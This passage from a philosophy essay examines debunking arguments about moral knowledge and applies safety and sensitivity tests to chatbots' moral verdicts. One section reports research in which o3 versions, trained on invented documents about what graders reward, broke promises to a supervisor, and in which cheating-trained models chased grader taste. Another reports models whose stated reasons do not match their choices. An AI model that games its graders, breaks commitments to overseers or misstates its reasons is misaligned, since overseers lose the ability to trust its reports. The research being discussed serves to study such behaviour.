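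Faraci (2019), in *Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence*, has a better way to deal with such cases. He asks when a belief is true only by coincidence, and compares two people who believe that 89 is prime. Leo finds 89 in a textbook list headed "Some Prime Numbers", but the publisher has mislabelled a list of Fibonacci numbers, which start with 1, 1 and continue with each number the sum of the previous two. 89 happens to be prime as well. Lisa works through the possible factors of 89 and finds only 1 and 89. Only Leo's belief is true by coincidence, although numbers can't cause anything and 89 is both prime and a Fibonacci number in every possible world.

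Mathematicians distinguish coincidences from other results in a similar way. On a calculator's number pad, you can type a row, column or diagonal forwards and then backwards to get numbers such as 789987, 369963 and 159951. All sixteen of these numbers are divisible by 37. Checking them one at a time would confirm this but leave us wondering why. The explanation is that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. Every such number then equals 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. By contrast, two unrelated-looking equations in number theory both have exactly the positive solutions 1, 2, 3, 6 and 91, and mathematicians regard this as a coincidence because the only explanation they have is two separate proofs.

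Faraci takes from Marc Lange the idea that what is missing in the second case is a unified explanation, one that doesn't break into separate parts that each explain only some of the results. Applied to beliefs, this gives the following condition. A true belief is true by coincidence if:

1. no unified explanation covers both the belief and the truth it concerns,
2. the truth doesn't explain the belief, and
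3. the belief doesn't explain the truth.

The student who relied on the coin meets all three conditions, because the truth of her belief had no effect on the coin. This is a condition for being right by coincidence, not a rule about when to give up a belief. Faraci also leaves open what else a belief needs to not be a coincidence.

It isn't obvious how the fact that 89 is prime explains anything about Lisa. Perhaps she finds a remainder every time she divides because 89 has no factors besides 1 and itself. If she tried to put 89 pebbles into seven equal piles, five would always be left over, and arithmetic helps to explain why. Faraci thinks that if we became convinced that no explanation of any kind could connect her with the fact, we would start to wonder whether she was right by coincidence. For Faraci, this is the worry behind Benacerraf's problem.

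Non-naturalists can't easily make the same suggestion about wrongness. When someone thinks carefully about cruelty, her thoughts respond to the suffering it causes, and non-naturalists hold that the wrongness of cruelty is something further. Enoch's explanation doesn't satisfy Faraci either, because it isn't unified. Natural selection explains why we value survival, and the goodness of survival separately explains why we are right to. In *What's the coincidence in debunking?*, Bhogal likewise argues that a match can be a coincidence even when one thing helps to explain both sides of it.

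But an explanatory condition, like sensitivity, may exclude more than its defenders want. Korman notes that philosophers have raised similar doubts about causation, chance, words, reasons for belief and ordinary objects. So Clarke-Doane's argument about cars also threatens explanationists, who must either find a link between facts about composition and our beliefs or agree with Topey that everyday talk about trees requires only suitably arranged atoms. Explanationists even seem to have a reason to doubt their own principle if facts about what we ought to believe don't explain our opinions about those facts. Korman and Locke mention this difficulty but don't try to solve it.

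### Estrella's green book

*Debunking Epistemic Achievement and Undermining Defeat* offers another account of what is wrong with beliefs like Jack's. If knowledge is an achievement, a person knows something only when her own abilities contribute significantly to her being right. The paper describes a princess, Estrella, who believes everything in her green book because she loves the colour green. Her father predicts which book she will like and has his mathematicians fill it with truths. Her beliefs are safe and sensitive, but she deserves no credit for them, so they aren't knowledge.

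According to the paper, debunkers describe our moral beliefs in much the same way. If moral principles are necessary and evolution fixed our beliefs about them, our true moral beliefs are safe and sensitive, but we may deserve no credit for being right. Someone who learned that she deserves no credit would learn that she has no moral knowledge. It would then be odd for her to keep believing that promises create obligations while admitting that she doesn't know whether they do. The paper leaves open whether we really deserve no credit if evolution fixed our beliefs.

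Estrella's case is a poor guide to ours, for much the same reason as the case of Temp and his broken thermometer. If she learned the whole story, she would have an excellent reason to trust her book. Suppose instead that her father had filled it with whatever would keep her healthy. She would deserve just as little credit as before, but if she learned how he had chosen the sentences, she should stop trusting the book. The difference seems to be whether the sentences are in the book because they are true, as explanationists would say.

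### Protons and electrons

Bhogal also thinks that explanationists are right, but doubts that they can win by comparing cases like these. Instead of asking whether someone is justified in a particular moral belief, Bhogal treats debunking as an argument about which theories to accept:

1. If non-naturalism is true, the match between our moral beliefs and the moral truths is a big coincidence.
2. We have reason to reject theories that lead to big coincidences.
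3. So we have reason to reject either non-naturalism or the match.

A coincidence here is, roughly, a striking match that has no explanation. Suppose a friend tells you that she tossed a coin fifty times and got heads every time. This would be an enormous coincidence if she tossed a fair coin in the normal way, so you have reason to doubt either that the coin was fair or that she is telling the truth. The argument is not specific to beliefs, so Bhogal tests it on physics.

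Modalists will reject the second premise. They can say that an unexplained match is harmless as long as it is safe and sensitive in the way a belief can be. On Bhogal's version of these conditions, a match is safe if it could not easily have failed, and sensitive if each side would have been different had the other been different.

Protons and electrons have the same amount of charge, but with opposite signs. Suppose that a theory, T, has one basic law giving protons their charge and another giving electrons theirs, and that nothing connects the two laws. The match would then be safe, because the laws of nature could not easily have been different. It would also be sensitive if particles have their charges essentially, so that nothing with a different charge could have been an electron. In that case "if the proton's charge had been different, the electron's would have been too" is a counterpossible,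 and on the standard account it is trivially true, like the realist's counterpossible about killing for fun. But physicists would still have reason to doubt T, because it leaves the match unexplained.

In reality they have part of an explanation. Electric charge seems to come only in whole multiples of a basic amount, which makes it much less surprising that two particles have equal charges. It is still unsettled why charge comes in such multiples.

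One objection to this example that Bhogal considers is that T does explain the match, since it gives each particle's charge and the two charges are equal. Bhogal replies that this explains each charge but not why they match, just as a record of how your friend's thumb moved on each toss wouldn't explain why she always got heads. This reply is also a reason to doubt Baras's minimal explanation, which accounts for our moral beliefs and adds that they are necessarily true.

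Modalists could also deny that the match is sensitive. It is hard to say what would have happened under different laws, and many philosophers deny that charges are essential. Bhogal answers that scientists can judge whether T is a good theory without settling these questions. If they doubt T whether or not electrons have their charge essentially, insensitivity can't be what makes them doubt it. This answer is convincing. And if modalists stop requiring sensitivity, as Clarke-Doane does when he allows for impossible worlds, the charges pass their test even more easily.

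Modalists could also simply accept T. Bhogal objects by citing the hierarchy problem, a long-standing puzzle about the Higgs boson. In current theory, the particle's mass results from a "bare" mass and large corrections from its interactions with other particles. These must cancel almost exactly to leave the small mass physicists observe, as if a company's income and spending both ran to trillions of pounds and differed by a few pence. The values plausibly hold as a matter of natural law, but many physicists still see the cancellation as a reason to look for a deeper theory.

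The Higgs example is weaker evidence than the charges, because physicists disagree about it. Sabine Hossenfelder argues that such reasoning needs a probability distribution over the possible values, which nobody has. But the doubt about T doesn't depend on that dispute, and it is hard to imagine a physicist learning that two unrelated laws made the charges equal and not wondering why.

### Are moral beliefs like charges?

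A reviewer suggested to Bhogal that the moral case may differ from the charges in which side of the match is contingent. Both charges follow from laws, whereas in ethics only the moral principles are necessary, and our beliefs depend on history. It may therefore be more satisfying to explain the beliefs separately and stop there. Bhogal doesn't find this plausible, since the coin tosses were contingent too and explaining them one by one wasn't satisfying. Bhogal challenges modalists to say exactly which modal feature the moral match has and the charges lack.

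They might propose that even if nothing with a different charge could be an electron, the world could have contained some other light particle in the electron's place, with a charge that didn't match the proton's. T may puzzle us because we got the matching pair instead. By contrast, if moral principles are necessary, no other principles could have taken their place. But on some theories the laws of nature are themselves metaphysically necessary, and a physicist who accepted one of those theories would presumably still want to know why two unrelated laws gave the same number. So this proposal probably fails too.

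A stronger reply is that we may doubt T because it is improbable, not because it fails to explain something. T states both charges, so it implies that they match. But if a theory sets the charges independently, then for all we know in advance they could have had almost any values, and very few of the possible pairs match. A theory that ties the charges together therefore has a large advantage before we consider how satisfying its explanations are.

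Applying this reasoning to ethics means asking how likely it was, for all we knew in advance, that the beliefs evolution gave us would be true. The answer depends on what we may assume about the moral truths. If we set our moral beliefs aside, the match looks unlikely, as it does to Street. If we may use them, we already have a good idea of what the truths are, and Baras's calculation shows that we should have expected the match. A physicist who compares T with its rivals has to consider how likely equal charges were before anyone measured them. So the comparison with physics supports Bhogal's argument only if we also ask the realist to set her moral beliefs aside, which is more than Field or Enoch asked of her.

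We also know about the two matches in different ways. Physicists can measure the proton's charge and the electron's charge separately and compare the results. Nobody can do this with moral beliefs and moral facts. A realist concludes that her moral beliefs match the truth by going through them and judging again that each is true. Someone with a thoroughly mistaken morality would find just as good a match this way. So the realist has much weaker evidence for the match than the physicist has, and she could more easily give up her belief in it.

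If she gave it up and kept her non-naturalism, she would have to think that many of her moral beliefs were false. Bhogal deliberately leaves open whether she could still be justified in believing that killing for fun is wrong. She might be, if she is much more confident of that than of her other moral beliefs, but her position would be uncomfortable, because she would think that the same faculty had usually misled her. Bhogal's conclusion is therefore closer to Liggins's reading of Field than to the claim that disconnection undermines each of Dan's moral beliefs. On Bhogal's argument, the realist has to choose between a theory about what moral facts are and the view that she is mostly right about them. Most people who believe that slavery is wrong are surer of that than of any theory about what its wrongness consists in.

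## A language model's moral verdicts: which demands could they meet?

Dan has promised to meet Dustin for lunch. On the way, he finds a stranger who has fallen off her bicycle and broken her leg, and nobody else is around. He asks a chatbot whether he may break his promise to help her. It answers yes, and almost everyone would agree. The demands philosophers make of Dan's moral beliefs also apply to this answer, and some of them are easier to check in a chatbot than in a person.

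### Where the answer comes from

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train in two stages. First they adjust billions of numbers in it until it is good at predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, most of it written by people. People have written a great deal about promises and accidents, and most of them think that a broken leg matters more than a lunch, so "yes" is a likely continuation of Dan's question. Then people or automated graders score the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Few raters would give a high score to an answer that told Dan to leave the cyclist in the road.

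It is disputed whether a model that answers yes *believes* that Dan may help her. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs, but argues that we can still assess their output as claims to knowledge. If a chatbot with no access to tracking data tells you that your parcel will arrive on Tuesday, the claim is unjustified whatever is happening inside the program. Engineers often speak of beliefs more freely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe changing a model's "beliefs" by training it on documents that present a falsehood as fact. They cite evidence that a claim implanted this way affects how the model does on indirectly related tasks and survives hostile questioning. This looks like a belief if a belief is a state that guides what something does in many situations, but it may not be one if beliefs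 require consciousness.

We can apply the safety and sensitivity tests without settling whether a model has beliefs. As long as its verdicts are stable enough to test, we can ask whether it could easily have given a false verdict, or would still have given the same verdict if that verdict had been false. But if the model has no beliefs, it has no justification for evidence to take away, though evidence can still take away Dan's justification for believing its verdicts.

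### Matching people and matching the facts

Field asked platonists to explain why mathematicians' beliefs match the mathematical facts. It is much easier to explain why a language model's moral verdicts match people's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. This training explains why many people find Delphi's answers intuitive.

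Delphi's training on crowd workers' judgements explains a match between its verdicts and the moral facts only if those judgements match the facts too. If Jiang and colleagues had trained Delphi on the letters of slaveholders, its verdicts would have matched the slaveholders' judgements just as well.

Even if people are mostly right, a model's rate of agreement with them doesn't settle how often the model is right. Suppose people answer 90% of some yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and a model agrees with them on 90% of the questions. If it disagrees only where they are wrong, it answers every question correctly. If it disagrees only where they are right, it answers 80% correctly. If its disagreements are independent of their mistakes, it answers 82% correctly, 81% (0.9 × 0.9) by agreeing with people when they are right and 1% (0.1 × 0.1) by disagreeing when they are wrong.

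A realist could also adapt Enoch's explanation. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Spec's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. If these are at least somewhat good, training that favours answers in line with them will tend to produce true verdicts, just as selection for survival tended to produce true moral beliefs on Enoch's account.

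In one respect this explanation is better than Enoch's. Natural selection didn't favour survival because it was good, whereas OpenAI's staff presumably chose their values because they thought them good. They resemble the designers of Schechter's pocket calculator, who knew arithmetic. But if the model is right because its designers were, a non-naturalist still has to explain how the designers came to be right.

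### Changing the facts of the case

On the standard account of counterfactuals, the model's verdict that promises create obligations is trivially sensitive if the principle is a necessary truth, and so is the same sentence printed by a machine that strings words together at random. If we follow Topey and consider epistemically possible worlds, the verdict is insensitive for the same reason as Dan's belief. In a world physically like ours but where promises create no obligations, people would have written the same books, and a model trained on them would have given the same verdict.

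The verdict about lunch is contingent, so we can test its sensitivity by changing the circumstances. This is easier with a model than with a person, because we can type in the new circumstances, whereas we had to imagine what Dan would have thought in them. Suppose the cyclist is only resting on the grass, or an ambulance crew is already treating her and has asked people to keep back. Or suppose Dan has promised to drive Dustin to hospital for an urgent operation, and the cyclist has grazed her knee. In these cases Dan should keep his promise. If the model still answers that he may break it, it probably gives that answer whenever a cyclist is mentioned, which would make its original answer insensitive.

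Passing this test shows only that the verdict depends on Dan's description. If the cyclist is an actor rehearsing a scene and Dan doesn't realise, he will type the same question and get the same answer. The mistake then comes from his non-moral information, as it did when his phone was off and he missed Dustin's message.

Whoever runs the test also has to decide which changes make a moral difference. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) studied models' verdicts on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and made small changes to the posts. One change added an admission that the writer had reacted this way before. The models then blamed the writer more often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat such admissions as persuasion, but a record of bad behaviour may well be relevant to blame. If it is, the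 models were responding to the facts. As Korman found with the children and the cat, nobody can tell whether a verdict is sensitive to the moral facts or just swayed by persuasion without making a moral judgement.

### Asking again in other words

To judge whether a person could easily have judged differently, we have to estimate what happens in near worlds, but we can ask a model the same question a hundred times. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answers may vary. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated a question, their four models contradicted themselves in roughly 4% to 13% of cases. A fresh answer to the same question is about as near a possibility as there could be, so on Williamson's version of safety, and probably on Pritchard's too, one false answer in a hundred would make a true verdict unsafe, though Dan might be satisfied with 99 true answers.

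Rewording the question can be a more serious problem. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the first study gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In the dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. A second study with 474 people used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, and the models tended to answer "no" to both.

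404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the bias towards "no" with a case close to Dan's. You are on an important call, and your roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers no when asked whether to leave the meeting to help, and also when asked whether to stay rather than help, so its advice depends on which question you ask. The bias can't explain why Dan's chatbot said yes, so the chatbot's answer is better evidence of a settled verdict than a "no" would have been.

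The final study looked for the cause of the bias in the training. A version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text didn't have the bias, but the version its developer then trained as a chatbot did. That makes sense if raters judge one answer at a time, because they won't notice when it contradicts the answer to a different question.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers shifted when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A model's "yes" may likewise reflect a judgement in favour of the action, a bias towards the word "yes", or the fact that "yes" was listed first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences by asking questions in pairs that differed in only one of these respects.

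Suppose a model chooses helping the cyclist 90% of the time when "yes" means helping her, and 60% of the time when "no" does. Huang estimates the model's stance by adding the two figures and subtracting one, which gives 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5 on a scale from −1 (never favours helping) to 1 (always favours helping). The model's bias towards the word "yes" is the difference, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

Huang ran about 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten recent models, some of them at several levels of reasoning. Every configuration had at least one such bias. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without extended reasoning, had almost no pull towards either word. But it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whether Huang asked if it approved of the action or if it opposed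 it, even when the labels were just A and B.

Huang also found that the models had fairly steady underlying views. When a model stated its decision in its own words and a second model classified that decision, the results agreed closely with separate ratings of how acceptable each course of action was (median correlation 0.87). So the same verdict may be unsafe if the model's method is answering yes-or-no questions but safe if its method is stating a decision in its own words, which is the generality problem again.

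Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found something similar with whole stories. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, no more than repeating the question would be expected to change. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since people tend to flatter themselves when they tell their own story. The effect of the instructions is harder to excuse. When the researchers varied whether the models gave their explanation before or after the verdict, or where the instructions appeared, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time.

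The unstable verdicts were concentrated in ambiguous cases, especially those where the model had found nobody at fault. Dan's case isn't ambiguous, so rewording his question probably wouldn't have changed the answer, but he also had little need for advice. People have more reason to seek advice about ambiguous cases, where a model's verdict is most likely to depend on how they word the question.

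Results for other recent models vary a lot. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that each of five model families kept its verdict on at least nine out of ten reworded scenarios, though ten is too few to measure a rate precisely. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested models' behavior in an insider-trading scenario. Llama 3.3 70B never broke the rules in some versions and broke them 88.7% of the time in others, although the versions differed only in details such as company names. Other models refused in every version. They may have a general disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned to refuse this one well-known scenario. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

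### Training the model again

A developer can also change a model's verdicts by training it further. Højmark and colleagues tested this on promises. They used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader rewards successful answers. Neither version had received safety training.

The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although using it was the way to complete its task.

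| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Whether the model ought to keep its word doesn't depend on what a grader rewards. If we treat keeping the promise as the model's verdict that it ought to, the late version's verdict looks unsafe, because different documents would have reversed it. Thousands of forged documents may be a remote possibility, but a developer can easily change what its graders actually reward, and a model may pick up on that.

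The result doesn't show that a finished chatbot would change its advice to Dan, because the study tested unfinished models on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may try to please its grader in one setting and not in another.

They also examined models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. After this training, gpt-oss-120b's coding style depended far more on what it had learned about the grader's taste. The average gap between the two sets of documents rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to cheat also increased their bad behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. So a developer who has never trained a model on anything to do with promises still can't assume that the model's verdicts about them have stayed the same.

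A more ordinary possibility is a change in policy. The October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec added guidance on human agency and on following social norms. It also dropped whole sections that told the model to love humanity and to be curious. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks this was a mistake. OpenAI's models follow the document only in part. By its own measure, OpenAI reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though the rules had changed since it trained the older models.

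No likely revision would lead a model to tell Dan to abandon the cyclist, because the books, the raters and the company's rules all favour helping her. The verdict could more easily have been different when a user is about to send an angry email that he may regret. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point this out but should leave the decision to him. A company that cared more about preventing harm and less about deferring to users could easily have written a different rule. Verdicts like this one depend on a meeting at OpenAI, much as Hannah's depended on the job in Charleston.

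Some revisions change which verdicts a model will state without changing the verdicts themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new rules let the model take a side when a user asks it to, but otherwise have it approach questions objectively. A refusal to judge may therefore reflect only what the developer wants the model to say.

Developers could also test safety more directly by training a model several times on the same text from different random starting points and counting how often the versions give the same verdict. Biologists can't rerun human evolution to find out whether we would have ended up like Darwin's hive-bees, but a company with enough computers can run a comparable experiment on a model.

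### What Dan might learn about the training

If modal security is true and Dan had good reason to trust the chatbot to begin with, learning about its training can undermine his belief only by giving him reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive.

| What Dan learns | Does it give him such a reason? |
|---|---|
| No moral fact influenced the training | No, for the reasons Clarke-Doane and Baras gave about people |
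| The model learned by predicting text | Not by itself, since most people who write about accidents think that one should help |
| The model tends to answer "no" however one asks | Yes if it said "no", but hardly if it said "yes" |
| The model gives whatever answer it expects its grader to like | Yes, if the grader could easily have liked a false answer |
| A chain of restaurants paid the developer to discourage cancellations | Yes if it told him to keep his lunch date, but not if it told him to break it |

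An explanationist will reject the answer in the first row. But many critics of language models rely on the second row, arguing that a program that only predicts text can't be a guide to what is right. By the standard of modal security, this argument is incomplete unless the critic adds that the prediction could easily have gone wrong. Pointing out that evolution gave us our moral beliefs is incomplete in the same way. An engineer could check the other three rows.

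### A chain that runs through people

At best, a language model's moral verdicts inherit whatever link people's moral beliefs have to the moral facts. Realists who identify moral facts with natural facts can say that moral facts explain some of our moral beliefs. If the wrongness of cruelty helped lead people to condemn it, it also helped produce the writing that developers trained the model on. The model's verdict is then connected with the fact in the way that a reader's belief about Namibia is connected with the country when the writer has been there. If the non-naturalist is right and no moral fact explains what people wrote, then no moral fact explains the model's answer either.

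The chatbot may also lose the link during training. Højmark and colleagues mention a program for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray, and so gave correct diagnoses for the wrong reason. Something similar could be true of Dan's chatbot. Two models might both tell him to help, one because the cyclist is hurt and the other because its graders like kind answers.

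The second model is like a student who has learned to write what his examiner wants to read. If she knows the subject, his answers still depend partly on the truth, but he will repeat her mistakes. An explanationist can say that this model's verdicts are linked to the facts, but only through its graders, so the link is no better than theirs. A modalist will object to the model only if its graders could easily have approved of something false.

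We can't settle which kind of model we have by asking it for its reasons. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the moral explanations of 13 models with the choices they made. Some gave sophisticated justifications for crude choices. The paper's hypothesis, which it calls "moral ventriloquism", is that models acquire the language of mature moral reasoning from their later training without going through the development that normally produces it. On Korman and Locke's final principle, a belief survives only if the things someone treats as reasons support it. If a model's stated reasons didn't produce its answer, they don't show us what it treats as a reason. A better guide is whether the answer changes when we change the facts of the case.

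### Should we assume that the model is mostly right?

Field lets the platonist assume that mathematicians' beliefs are mostly true, and the moral realist can likewise assume that our moral beliefs are mostly true. The rest of this section extends his reasoning to machines, which he never discussed.

Field makes the concession because his challenge concerns whether a person's own beliefs fit together. When she asks about a model's verdicts, she still starts from her own beliefs. If a verdict agrees with them, she already thinks it is right. If it disagrees, she can't assume it is right without giving up a belief of her own. So the concession covers the model's verdicts only where they agree with her beliefs.

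If models have beliefs, a model reasoning about itself could perhaps claim the concession. It would then be in the same position as the two societies that disagreed about slavery, each of which could calculate that it had been very likely to get the answer right. Someone who thinks that models have no beliefs can say that the concession doesn't apply to them.

It still matters how a model disagrees with us. If it says that Dan shouldn't leave the cyclist and also that he shouldn't stay with her, its two answers can't both be good advice, even on generous assumptions. But Cheung and colleagues also found that models were more altruistic than people about problems such as saving water in a drought. These verdicts are consistent, and many moral philosophers would say that the models were right and the people too selfish. Dolan reports that the researchers warn the altruism may come from training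 models to be helpful and harmless, not from deep moral reasoning. That may well be so, but evolution can explain why people favour themselves, and we can't work out from either explanation how much water to save.

A model's agreement with us about thousands of easy cases does not by itself show that it can judge hard ones. The model learned the easy answers from us, so it would have got them right whether or not it had any ability to judge hard cases. A doctor's earlier diagnoses can earn her some trust on hard cases because we can compare them with what happened to her patients.

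The model could still change our minds by giving an argument. Suppose the argument starts from Dan's belief that a stranger's broken leg matters more than his lunch, and then raises the question of what difference it would make if she were in another country and the price of the lunch would pay for her treatment. Dan doesn't have to assume the model is reliable to consider this. He can check each step against his own beliefs, as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing who wrote it.

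The new Model Spec suggests a similar division of labour. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model that privately decides what future society should choose "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment", but a model may point out consequences that people have overlooked and help them reconsider.
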